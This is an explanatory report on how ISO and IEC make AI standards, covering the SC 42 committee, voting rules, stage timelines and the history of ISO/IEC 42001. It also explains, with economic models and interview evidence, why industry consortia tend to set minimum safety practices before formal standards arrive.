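# Why ISO and IEC standards trail industry practice, and how industry consortia set minimum safety practices first

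## What formal standards bodies and industry consortia do

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something, such as a shipping container, a plug socket or a company's customer data. Formal standards bodies write many of these documents. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. These bodies adopt standards through set consensus procedures, and governments widely recognise the results. Industry consortia, which are groups of firms that often compete with each other, write similar documents to agree on shared practices, under rules they set themselves.

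Formal standards bodies and industry consortia both work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, but at different speeds. An ISO standard usually takes 18 to 36 months, and the firms that build the most capable models revise their methods many times in that period. Consortia have set some minimum safety practices in the meantime.

### What counts as a standard

The word "standard" has a narrow and a wide meaning. The narrow one comes from Guide 2, *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a vocabulary that ISO and IEC share and confirmed as current in August 2024. Under this definition, which Roberts and Ziosi quote in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a standard must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", and it must give rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, with the aim of bringing order to some area of activity. The wide meaning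 covers any rule on quality or performance that an expert body writes, whether or not governments recognise that body, so it includes the output of business consortia. Roberts and Ziosi use the narrow meaning and call the consortia's documents "standards-like".

Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and does not require unanimity. The leaders of a committee judge whether it has reached consensus. The joint rule book, *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), requires them to try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but they can record the objection and proceed. The objector can appeal but has no veto. This edition is the first to apply one set of procedures across both organisations. Rossi (2026), an ISO director, gave 5 October 2026 as the date it would enter into force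 in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

### Who sits in ISO and IEC, and who votes

Countries, not companies, vote in ISO and IEC, each represented by a single national body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States, and BSI represents the United Kingdom. Some countries have different national bodies in ISO and IEC, and in joint committees the two must share one delegation and one vote.

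A national body chooses how involved to be in each committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote on the committee's formal questions and contribute to its meetings. An observing member (O-member) receives the documents and may comment. A national body that is neither may still vote on the late drafts of a full standard.

Working groups of experts, a level below, do most of the writing. National bodies appoint most of these experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than for their country. An engineer at an AI company can therefore draft much of a standard, although the company has no vote on it.

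The committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint technical committee that the two organisations run for information technology. It first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ANSI provides the secretariat. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also from the United States, but the rules require a chair to set national positions aside and give the chair no vote. In late 2024 the leaders of the main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating and 25 observing countries, while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reported 48 participating members in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

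Outside organisations can take part as liaisons. They can comment but not vote, and the committee must treat their comments like those of a national body. ISO's list of liaisons for SC 42 includes the European Commission, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and two groups with AI companies among their members, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the consortium of leading AI developers, is not on the list.

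Although each country's vote counts equally, some participants have more influence than others. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and several said that large technology companies place experts in many countries' national committees at once, and so help to shape several votes. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Small firms and delegates from poorer countries face the same difficulty, and those delegates often abstain. One participant thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. These are insiders' impressions, and nobody publishes the attendance and drafting records needed to test them.

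### Four kinds of document

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, and only one of them is a full standard.

- An International Standard needs the votes of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it.
- A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or one on which the committee cannot yet agree a full standard; it also needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote.
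- A Technical Report (TR) gives information, such as survey results or the state of the art, and contains no requirements or recommendations; a simple majority is enough.
- A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) answers an urgent market need, passes by simple majority, and after six years at most the committee must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

To become a full standard, a draft needs votes in favour from at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If all 48 participating members of SC 42 vote for or against a draft and no other country votes, the draft needs 36 votes in favour. Thirty-two would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the 16 votes against would break the one-quarter rule. Abstentions do not count.

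The PAS can be confusing because an ISO help page says it reflects a broader consensus than a TS, yet the ISO/IEC voting rules set a lower bar for it. JTC 1 also uses the name for a process through which approved outside groups submit finished specifications. When ISO publishes something on an AI topic, it matters which of the four document types it is, since a Technical Report places no requirement on anyone.

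### How a consortium differs

An industry consortium has no member countries and does not have to follow the ISO/IEC Directives. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), for example, writes specifications for recording where digital content came from. MLCommons builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing AI systems.

| | Formal standards body (ISO, IEC) | Industry consortium |
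|---|---|---|
| Members | National bodies, one per country | Firms, and sometimes others, that the group admits |
| Voting | One vote per country in joint committees | Whatever the group's own rules provide |
| Openness | Experts enter through a national body or a liaison; cost and time keep many out | The group decides who joins and who sees drafts |
| Speed | Usually 18 to 36 months for a standard | Usually faster, with no common timetable |
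| Recognition | Trade rules encourage governments to use its standards | No automatic status |

The distinction between formal standards bodies and industry consortia is less clear in practice than in the table. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) both write widely used standards under mature procedures, but neither works through national delegations. The table's entry on speed rests on what Roberts and Ziosi heard in interviews, not on a count of documents. Still, the difference in speed is easy to explain, because a handful of firms that already do similar work have fewer people to persuade than 48 delegations do, and they don't have to wait for each country to consult at home.

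The main objection to consortia is that a small group of firms can agree quickly partly because the people who might object take no part. Formal bodies also have trouble with participation, as the interviews show, but their rules require a committee to respond to every comment it receives. Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies standardise well-established matters at a general level, while consortia and government AI safety institutes write the detailed technical specifications that change with the technology.

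### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO standards are voluntary when published. They become legally binding only when a law or regulation uses them as its technical basis, as Buthe (2010) explains in *Standards for Global Markets*. Governments often do this, which saves them from writing complex specifications themselves.

The European Union uses a gentler version of this method. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to support the rules for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a firm that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the law. A firm may choose another approach, but it must then show that its approach satisfies the Act. Most firms will probably follow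 the standard because it is easier.

Trade law adds a weaker incentive. A World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, but it has broad exceptions for cases where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, and countries use these exceptions.

Purchasers, insurers and courts can also give a standard force. A purchaser can write a standard into a contract, so that a supplier that ignores it is in breach. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association with an interest in keeping rules uniform across borders, urged governments to cite standards in their own purchasing instead of country-specific requirements. An insurer can make compliance with a standard a condition of cover. A court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care can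 treat a standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. This does not turn the standard into law, but a firm that departed from it then has to explain why.

A standard often reaches buyers through certification. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation must run a process, not the result its product must achieve. Independent auditors can check a company against it, and the company can show the certificate to customers. Some companies, including Anthropic, have begun to use it, but Roberts and Ziosi found that such uptake was the exception for AI standards. Their interviewees worried that a certificate for a particular model would soon lose its value because developers keep changing their models, and thought certifying the organisation might make more sense. In some industries a dominant buyer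 can force a standard on all its suppliers, but AI has no such buyer because so many different sectors use the same few models.

Parties to a contract, insurers and courts can rely on a consortium's document as easily as on an ISO standard, but the trade rules and the EU's presumption of compliance apply only to documents from recognised bodies. This is the strongest reason for a consortium to bring its practices to a formal body eventually, if it wants them to carry legal weight across borders.

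### Why firms adopt some standards unprompted

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes two problems that standards solve. The first is coordination. Railways need the same gauge and phones need the same signals, and a firm that departs from the common design mostly hurts itself. The second is harm to outsiders, such as pollution, which economists call an externality. This resembles the prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although all would do better if everyone cooperated.

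In a simple example with invented numbers, two firms each choose a plug design. Each firm earns 3 if the designs match and nothing if they don't. The firms may disagree about whose design to use, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching, so nobody needs to police the agreement.

The same two firms might also have to decide whether to run a costly safety test before each launch. If both test, each earns 3. If both skip it, each earns 2, because accidents damage trust in the whole industry. If only one skips it, that firm reaches the market first and earns 4, while the firm that tested earns 1. Whatever the other firm does, skipping earns a firm 1 more than testing, so both skip and earn 2 when they could have earned 3. A penalty larger than 1 for skipping, such as a fine, a lost contract or a damaged reputation, would make testing the better choice. These figures cover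 only the two firms. People injured in accidents have no say in the decision, which strengthens the case for a penalty.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that firms write and adopt connecting standards with little encouragement, but typically need a regulatory, reputational or commercial incentive to do the same for standards that limit harm. They use this distinction to explain why some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work. These developers' products function without a common AI standard, whereas the Internet could not have worked without common protocols. The Internet is also a limited precedent for standards that limit harm, because the newer groups that displaced ISO there, such as the IETF, were writing connecting standards, which firms wanted anyway. The interviews covered only fairness in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present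 their sample as representative. However, their argument does not depend on the sample, and it applies at least as strongly to expensive safety tests.

Most safety practices are meant to limit harm. Exceptions include a common format for reporting security flaws, which is useful to each firm only if the others use it too. A firm that has publicly agreed to a practice alongside its rivals risks its reputation if it drops the practice and outsiders can find out, so the incentive to keep to it need not come from a government.

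### A practice that came before any standard

A minimum safety practice is a specific action that every member of a group agrees to take, stated so that an outsider could tell whether it was done. For example, "Before each release, we test the model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and we publish a summary of the results" qualifies because anyone can look for the summary. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify because it doesn't name an action that an outsider could check.

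Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is already common among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them describe this testing in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The industry was producing these frameworks by 2024. In April 2026, Indiplomacy (2026) reported, more than 250 experts met in Singapore for a meeting of SC 42. The items for discussion included ISO/IEC 42119-8, which was still a proposal, on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

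## How ISO and IEC make a standard, and how long each step takes

An ISO or IEC standard goes through up to seven stages. National bodies vote at three of them and comment at a fourth, and at their default lengths these voting and comment periods total 38 weeks. Drafting and dealing with comments usually take much longer. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, took almost 40 months from project approval to publication.

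Some of the rules are new. As Rossi announced, the edition of the *Directives* that took effect in October 2026 also replaced the separate supplement for JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. SC 42 therefore now follows the same timetable as other ISO and IEC committees, but it developed ISO/IEC 42001 under the older rules.

### The seven stages

| Stage | Who acts | What it takes to move on | Formal time |
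|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary item (optional) | Committee | A committee decision to start, then a proposal | Up to 24 months |
| New work item proposal (NP) | Participating members | Two-thirds of those voting, and usually five that commit experts | 12 weeks, or 8 |
| Working draft (WD) | Working group | Consensus among the experts, without a vote | None set |
| Committee draft (CD) | Committee members comment | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
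| Enquiry draft (DIS in ISO, CDV in IEC) | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies | The same thresholds as the enquiry draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Central office in Geneva | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

A committee can register a preliminary item to study a subject that is not ready for a formal project. For example, at its April 2024 meeting in Seoul, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) registered one on how to audit an AI management system. The central office cancels any preliminary item that its committee does not turn into a proposal within 24 months.

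National bodies, other committees and outside organisations with category A liaison, the closest kind, can propose new work, so a consortium with that status can propose a standard. The proposer names a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. The vote takes 12 weeks by default, as in the ballot that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 requested in October 2024 on a standard for describing machine-learning models. The chair can now shorten the vote to eight weeks after consulting the proposer and the central office. At least five participating members must also agree to provide experts, or four in a committee with 16 or fewer participating members. A vote against the proposal counts only if the national body explains it.

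The working group then writes the working draft. This stage has no time limit of its own, only the overall limit on the project. When the experts agree on a text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft.

Countries do most of their negotiating at the committee stage. Members have eight weeks to comment, which the chair can extend to 16, and the secretariat has four more weeks to compile the comments. It then proposes a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the next stage. If it does not propose a meeting and two participating members object, the committee must meet to discuss the draft. The ISO/IEC rules do not limit the number of committee drafts. If the chair is unsure whether the committee has reached consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the question.

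The enquiry draft is the first text on which every national body can vote. A vote against it counts only if it comes with technical comments. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication.
- If it passes but needs technical changes, the committee prepares a final draft or holds one more enquiry vote, of eight weeks.
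- If it fails, the committee can revise it and vote again, return to the committee stage, turn it into a Technical Specification or cancel the project.

National bodies can only accept or reject the final draft. The committee keeps any technical comments on it for the next review of the standard, even if they are correct and easy to act on. The enquiry stage is therefore the last chance to propose technical changes.

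### The 36-month limit

ISO used to offer development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. Each track began when the committee approved the proposal and, according to an ISO planning chart, ended with publication. A project that missed a limit date would eventually be cancelled unless action was taken.

The current rules set a single limit of 36 months. The period still starts once the committee has approved the proposal and registered the project, so the proposal vote and any preliminary work do not count. The project must reach the enquiry stage by month 30 and the approval stage, where the final draft begins, by month 36. If it misses either date, the central office cancels it automatically. A committee can request one extension of up to 12 months for a full standard or an amendment to one.

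Rossi's circular calls this timeline stricter. The automatic cancellation is stricter, but the limit itself is looser than before because it applies to the start of the approval stage instead of publication. The central office then has 12 weeks to send out the final draft, national bodies have six weeks to vote, and publication can take another six. A project that meets every deadline can therefore take about 44 months from the opening of its proposal vote to publication, or 56 months with the extension. Two years of preliminary work would bring the longer figure to more than six and a half years.

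The new limit also applies to projects already under way. Hamaoka (濱岡, 2026) explained in *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a presentation for the Japanese Standards Association, that from 5 October 2026 the central office would cancel projects that had passed 36 months. Projects that already had an extension would move to the new maximum of 36 months plus a 12-month extension. The extension was previously nine months.

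Committees must also check whether the market still needs each project. If a standard would arrive so late that firms would adopt another solution first, the *Directives* require the committee to cancel the project or turn it into another kind of document. This rule matters for AI because firms may settle on a practice long before a committee finishes its draft.

### A worked timetable

The default periods for votes and comments are 12 weeks for the proposal, eight for one committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and six for the final draft, a total of 38 weeks. The total used to be 48 weeks, because ISO's chart allowed about eight weeks to translate the enquiry draft, and ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* gave the final vote eight weeks. The current rules for the enquiry stage set no translation period, but if translation still takes eight weeks, the total is 46.

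The timetable below adds time for drafting. It allows a year for the working draft, because ISO/IEC 42001 took up to 13 months to reach the committee stage. It allows 26 weeks to resolve comments on the committee draft, because SC 42 holds two plenary meetings a year and its working groups meet in person in the same weeks. The groups also hold calls between meetings, so a simple draft could move faster.

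| Step | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal vote | 12 | Default |
| Working draft | 52 | Estimate |
| Comments on the committee draft | 8 | Default |
| Dealing with comments and redrafting | 26 | Estimate |
| Translating the enquiry draft | 8 | ISO's earlier allowance |
| Enquiry vote | 12 | Fixed |
| Dealing with comments and finishing the text | 16 | Maximum |
| Preparing and sending out the final draft | 12 | Maximum |
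| Final vote | 6 | Fixed |
| Publication | 6 | Maximum |
| **Total** | **158** | |

The whole process takes about three years, and votes and formal comment periods take up about a quarter of that time. The project reaches the approval stage 122 weeks (about 28 months) after the committee approves the proposal, which leaves about eight months to spare.

A second committee draft would use up all of that time. It would add eight weeks for comments and, on the same estimate, 26 weeks for redrafting, so the project would reach the approval stage after 156 weeks, almost exactly at the 36-month limit. These estimates suggest that a committee has time for only one substantial round of redrafting, and that a third draft would require the extension.

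### The shortest path

A committee can skip several steps. The preliminary item is optional, and the chair can omit the committee stage if the working group's experts already agree. The final draft is unnecessary if the enquiry vote leads to no technical changes. A proposer can also save drafting time by attaching a finished text. The 2022 version of ISO's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* form allowed the proposer to ask for the draft to go straight to the enquiry stage.

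On this path, an eight-week proposal vote, a 12-week enquiry vote and six weeks for publication take 26 weeks, or about six months, plus some administrative time. The path requires a draft so mature that no comment from any country leads to a technical change, which is unlikely for a new subject such as testing frontier AI models. Skipping only the final draft saves about a month, since ISO's chart allowed about five months for the last steps with a final draft and four without one. Documents that an outside group has already published have a separate adoption process.

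### The history of ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 approved the proposal for ISO/IEC 42001 on 26 August 2020 and gave it to the working group on foundational standards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 5394 Information Technology* still lists the proposal under its original number. By late September 2021 the project was at the committee stage.

The enquiry draft followed more than 13 months later, on 9 November 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). Five days later, BSI opened the draft to public comment in the United Kingdom, as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022) records. Anyone with a free account had seven weeks to comment, until 2 January 2023.

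National bodies voted on the final draft from 6 October to 1 December 2023, under the older eight-week voting period, according to the front page of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The standard came out on 18 December, 17 days after voting closed.

| Period | Length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the proposal to the enquiry draft | 115 weeks | 67% |
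| Enquiry draft to the start of the final vote | 47 weeks | 27% |
| Final vote | 8 weeks | 5% |
| End of the vote to publication | 2.5 weeks | 1% |

ISO/IEC 42001 took about 173 weeks from start to finish. The ballot on one committee draft, the enquiry vote and the final vote would have taken 28 of those weeks, or about a sixth. Shorter ballots would have made little difference, since halving all three would have saved only 14 weeks. Today's deadlines allow 40 weeks between the start of the enquiry vote and the start of the final vote. ISO/IEC 42001 took 47, although translation may have taken up some of those weeks.

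The standard was also almost four months late by ISO's own measure. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), gives a due date of 26 August 2023, exactly 36 months after approval. Under the current rules, the project would have met the month-30 deadline for the enquiry stage. It would probably have missed the month-36 deadline by a few weeks and needed an extension, because ISO/IEC released the final draft on 22 September 2023.

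The process continued in Europe after publication in Geneva. DIN's *Information technology* (2026) lists the German version of a European edition that is dated 2026 but uses the 2023 text.

### How other AI standards compare

ISO/IEC 42001 was not unusually slow for SC 42. By September 2022 the committee had published three other full standards on AI. The dates in the 2021 plan and in the committee's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) show how long each one took.

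| Standard | Subject | Start | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terminology | April 2018 | July 2022 | 51 |
| ISO/IEC 23053 | Framework for machine-learning systems | April 2018 | June 2022 | 50 |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | Governance of AI by organisations | November 2018 | April 2022 | 41 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | August 2020 | December 2023 | 40 |

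The four projects in the table took about 45 months on average, and each took longer than the usual 18 to 36 months. The true average may be higher, because ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 were already approved when the new committee took them over in April 2018, and the table omits slower projects. ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management, was still unfinished in September 2022, 43 months after its approval.

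However, later standards may be quicker, because these were the first AI standards of a new committee and the pandemic moved five plenary meetings in a row online. Technical Reports were generally faster. SC 42 had published six on AI by September 2022, but the four for which the 2022 plan gives publication dates still took between 19 and 40 months.

### Review and revision

Under the older system, committees normally reviewed each standard within five years. From May 2027, each document will instead have a stability date, the year until which the committee expects the text to stay the same. For a standard's first edition, this date can be at most five years away. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. If it confirms the document, it can set a new date up to 12 years ahead, and can do so any number of times.

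The change leaves a gap of several months. According to Hamaoka's presentation, reviews already under way will continue, but no new systematic reviews will start after 5 October 2026, and committees were still waiting for detailed guidance in July.

A five-year limit means a decision on ISO/IEC 42001 is due by the end of 2028. In June 2026 ISO still listed the first edition, with no sign of a revision. If SC 42 confirmed the standard in 2028, the present text could remain in place until 2040. But the committee can start a revision at any time. The *Directives* allow a committee to begin work on a standard's second edition while the first is still at the enquiry stage.

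A revision is a new project with the same drafting stages, votes and 36-month limit as a first edition, except that a committee decision replaces the 12-week proposal vote. This cuts the total default time for votes and comments from 38 weeks to 26. If SC 42 decided in December 2026 to revise ISO/IEC 42001 and took as long as it did the first time, the new edition would appear in April 2030. If it waited until the end of 2028 and used all the time the rules allow without an extension, the new edition would appear in mid-2032, almost nine years after the committee finished the current text.

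Smaller changes are not necessarily quicker. An amendment changes only part of a standard but goes through the same stages as a revision. A correction can fix an error, but committees may not use one to update outdated information. A clarification answers an urgent question from users and should take four weeks once the responsible group accepts the request, but it cannot change any requirement.

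Updating a specification can take years. SC 42 expected to publish ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well AI systems classify data, in late 2022. By June 2026, ISO had registered the enquiry draft of its replacement, which will be a full standard covering more kinds of task, but the 12-week vote had not begun.

If a document needs frequent changes, the committee has one alternative, which is to ask for a maintenance agency, a standing group that keeps the document up to date under rules approved by ISO's or IEC's technical management board. The committee has to ask early so that the board can decide before the standard is published.

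## Why committees take longer than the timetable

Votes and formal comment periods took only about a sixth of the time that SC 42 spent on ISO/IEC 42001. Most of the rest went on drafting and settling disagreements. This work is slow mainly because participants have money at stake, few people have enough time, the science is often unsettled, and many countries have to accept the same text.

Each cause of delay is visible while a project is under way. Anyone can follow the project's stage and dates in ISO's catalogue. Committee members can also read the successive drafts and compiled comments, which reveal much more.

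### Rivals who hold out for their own method

Economists compare a committee split between two proposals to a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides bear the burden of delay until one gives up. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees with markets, where firms adopt a design and hope that others follow. In its model, the committee was slower but more likely to bring the firms to a common standard, and it did better overall even with the value of speed taken into account.

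Suppose two firms each want a standard to use their own test method. The firm whose method wins earns W, and the firm that concedes earns a smaller amount, L. Until one concedes, each loses c a month in staff time and business. Levin's lecture notes, *Wars of Attrition* (2004), derive how quickly each side gives up.

Holding out for another month costs a firm c. It gains W − L if the other side concedes in that month. If the other side concedes at a rate of λ per month, the expected gain from holding out is about λ(W − L). When this is more than c, the firm should hold out, and when it is less, the firm should concede at once. The firm is willing to do either only if the two are equal, which gives:

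λ = c/(W − L)

Either firm can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2λ, and the expected wait is 1/(2λ), or:

(W − L)/(2c)

If W − L is $12 million and c is $0.5 million, each firm has about a 4% chance of conceding in any month, and the expected wait is 12 months. The table gives the expected wait for other invented figures.

| Gain from winning instead of conceding (W − L) | Monthly cost of delay to each side (c) | Expected wait |
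|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $0.5 million | 12 months |
| $24 million | $0.5 million | 24 months |
| $12 million | $1 million | 6 months |
| $12 million | $0.1 million | 60 months |

The contest is wasteful. In the 12-month example, each firm has an even chance of gaining $12 million, which is worth $6 million, but expects to spend $6 million on the fight, so on average neither does better than if it had conceded on the first day. Tossing a coin at the start would leave each firm $6 million better off on average. The chance of a concession is the same every month, so after a year without agreement, the expected wait is still 12 months.

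Levin notes that the contest can end immediately, with nothing wasted, if one side concedes because it expects the other never to give in. The formula gives an odd result when the stakes are unequal. If one firm would gain 10 from winning and the other 5, the firm with more to gain loses two times out of three. Levin thinks it may be more realistic for the firm with less at stake to drop out at once, and he shows that the model moves toward this outcome if there is a small chance that either side will never concede.

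Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a draft of an article published in 2012, also let proposals differ in quality, with each sponsor knowing only the quality of its own. The sponsor of a better proposal has more to gain from winning and holds out longer, so the better proposal wins. Delay therefore helps the committee choose well, but the losses from waiting can be large. The time each sponsor holds out is proportional to its vested interest, (W − L)/L, where W and L are now the winner's and loser's shares of the standard's value. If the winner gets 60% and the loser 40%, the vested interest is 0.5. If they get 75% and 25%, it is 2, and each sponsor waits four times as long. With no vested interest, both sides want the better proposal and there is no delay.

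Firms could pay each other to concede, but standards bodies discourage this. Such payments could raise competition-law problems, and firms might submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a neutral participant could instead break the deadlock after a period of argument, even without knowing which proposal is better. By then the weakest proposals will probably have been withdrawn.

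The model does not fit ISO and IEC perfectly, because a single objector cannot block a draft there, although a large enough minority can. The model also assumes that both sides prefer either proposal to no standard. A firm that would rather have no safety requirement may lose nothing from delay, and may even save money. It then has no reason to concede, so a dispute over a safety standard could last longer than the formula predicts.

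Knowing what each participant stands to lose helps in recognising this problem in a live project. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) identifies several sources of conflict, including existing products that would need redesigning, a rival's head start and patents on one of the methods. The draft may also show signs of a truce, such as optional parts that suit particular suppliers, or a "framework" that covers only the points on which the firms could compromise. If the same delegations repeat an objection after the committee has answered it in detail, they are probably holding out.

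### How much commercial conflict slowed Internet standards

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees* (final version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), measured this kind of delay at the IETF, which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. As the Internet became commercial, companies had more reason to care which design became the standard. For example, the IETF's instant messaging group received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while they were competing for that market.

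The IETF publishes its drafts and emails, so Simcoe could follow each proposal from its first version to its last. His sample contained 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. For each group, he calculated the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial Internet addresses. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio and used it as a rough measure of how much money was at stake.

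The more commercial groups might have had harder subjects, so Simcoe used a second type of IETF document as a control. These documents provide information or describe experiments. They go through the same publication process as standards, but the IETF does not endorse them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. A difficult subject or a slow chair should delay both types of document, while a fight over whose design wins should delay only the standards. Simcoe measured how the gap in delay between the two types changed as groups became more commercial.

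Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control documents. Other versions of the comparison gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days. The average standard took 774 days. The effect was larger for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were launching new products, than for the older protocols underneath.

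Standards with an author from a university or non-profit organisation also took about five months longer, relative to the control documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise. An academic who works on a single standard cannot give way on it in return for support on another, as a company can.

This is strong evidence that commercial conflict slows committees, although Simcoe had to infer the conflict from email addresses. The figure of 7.8 days should not be applied to SC 42, because the IETF works through individuals instead of countries, and the study covered standards that make products work together, which firms generally want. SC 42's experience is consistent with the finding, since its Technical Reports, which contain no requirements, have generally taken less time than its full standards. The easier approval rules for reports may explain part of that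 difference.

### What insiders say about AI committees

Nobody has done a similar study of AI standards, because formal bodies publish too little about who drafts them. The interviews by Roberts and Ziosi are the closest substitute. Roberts and Ziosi chose 50 people who wrote standards in formal bodies, worked for competing institutions such as consortia, or used standards in government or business. They wanted this mix so they could find patterns that held across the groups and check the accounts of standards writers, who have an interest in promoting their own institutions. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

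The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help to make language models fairer, but they described four challenges:

- Few organisations adopt AI standards, partly because formal bodies, consortia and government institutes publish overlapping documents.
- Standards bodies are used to technical questions and have little experience with questions about values.
- Civil society groups, smaller companies and poorer countries take too little part.
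- The technology is complex and changes faster than the committees can work.

Low adoption can delay a committee indirectly, because a company that does not expect to use a standard has little reason to send its engineers to help write it.

Interviews like these can show that a problem exists, but not how many months it adds. The focus on fairness also makes the findings harder to apply to other safety subjects. People disagree about what is fair, and discrimination laws differ between countries. People probably disagree less about whether an AI model should help someone make a biological weapon, so the interviews may exaggerate how often values will divide a committee. But Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it is a relatively mature field. The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is newer, so scientific uncertainty may be a bigger problem there.

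### Few people have enough time

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write their standards, so the experts or their employers pay for their time and travel. In their 2009 draft, Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium or large company using standards would spend $50,000 a year on each standards organisation it joined, and a magazine's estimate that IBM spent $500 million on standards work in 2005. These figures are old, but they show why a small charity or start-up might stay away.

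These costs also affect who takes part. Everyone can use a finished standard, so a firm with little at stake may leave the work to others. Firms with a strong interest in one solution are more likely to pay to take part, which makes conflict more likely.

Members' time matters as much as their money. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described a company specialist who can spend 80 hours a week on the work and a civil society expert who can spend five. If a committee takes 26 weeks to redraft a text, the specialist has 2,080 hours for it and the expert has 130. A committee will move slowly if it waits for its part-time members, and will depend on people paid by large companies if it doesn't.

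Attempts to involve more people can cause further delay. Several interviewees said that some new participants could not attend regularly, and that others joined late and reopened questions the committee had almost settled. Some did not understand the procedures. Roberts and Ziosi recommend better training and small, continuing grants for academics and participants from poorer countries. The grants could reduce the delay as well as the imbalance by letting the same people keep attending.

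Some leading AI developers do not take part in the committee. Their absence may reduce commercial conflict, but it leaves the committee without people who carry out the newest practices. The remaining experts have to work out what these companies do from what the companies publish.

Attendance lists can reveal these problems if they show many new names at each meeting, or no one from a company that already uses the practice in question. The compiled comments may show that a few delegations are doing most of the work. If the minutes show the committee revisiting earlier decisions, that suggests it is losing time to turnover.

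### The best method is not yet known

A committee can't easily standardise a method that experts are still trying to develop. Roberts and Ziosi's case study shows this. Researchers know a good deal about bias in systems that classify people, such as a program that accepts or rejects job applicants. They can count how many applicants from each demographic group it accepts. But a language model writes text for many purposes, so there is often no simple outcome to count, and experts have not agreed on what to measure instead.

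Standards that suited older systems may be of limited use for newer ones. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 specification, covers ways to measure and treat bias in AI systems but does not focus on language models. Some important properties of an AI system may also become apparent only after people start to use it. A committee may choose the wrong test if it does not wait for this evidence, but waiting will delay publication.

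Uncertainty also makes conflicts harder to resolve. If nobody can measure reliably which of two methods works better, participants have good reason to distrust a company that recommends its own. Farrell and Simcoe make this point about compatibility standards in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, and it applies equally to safety tests.

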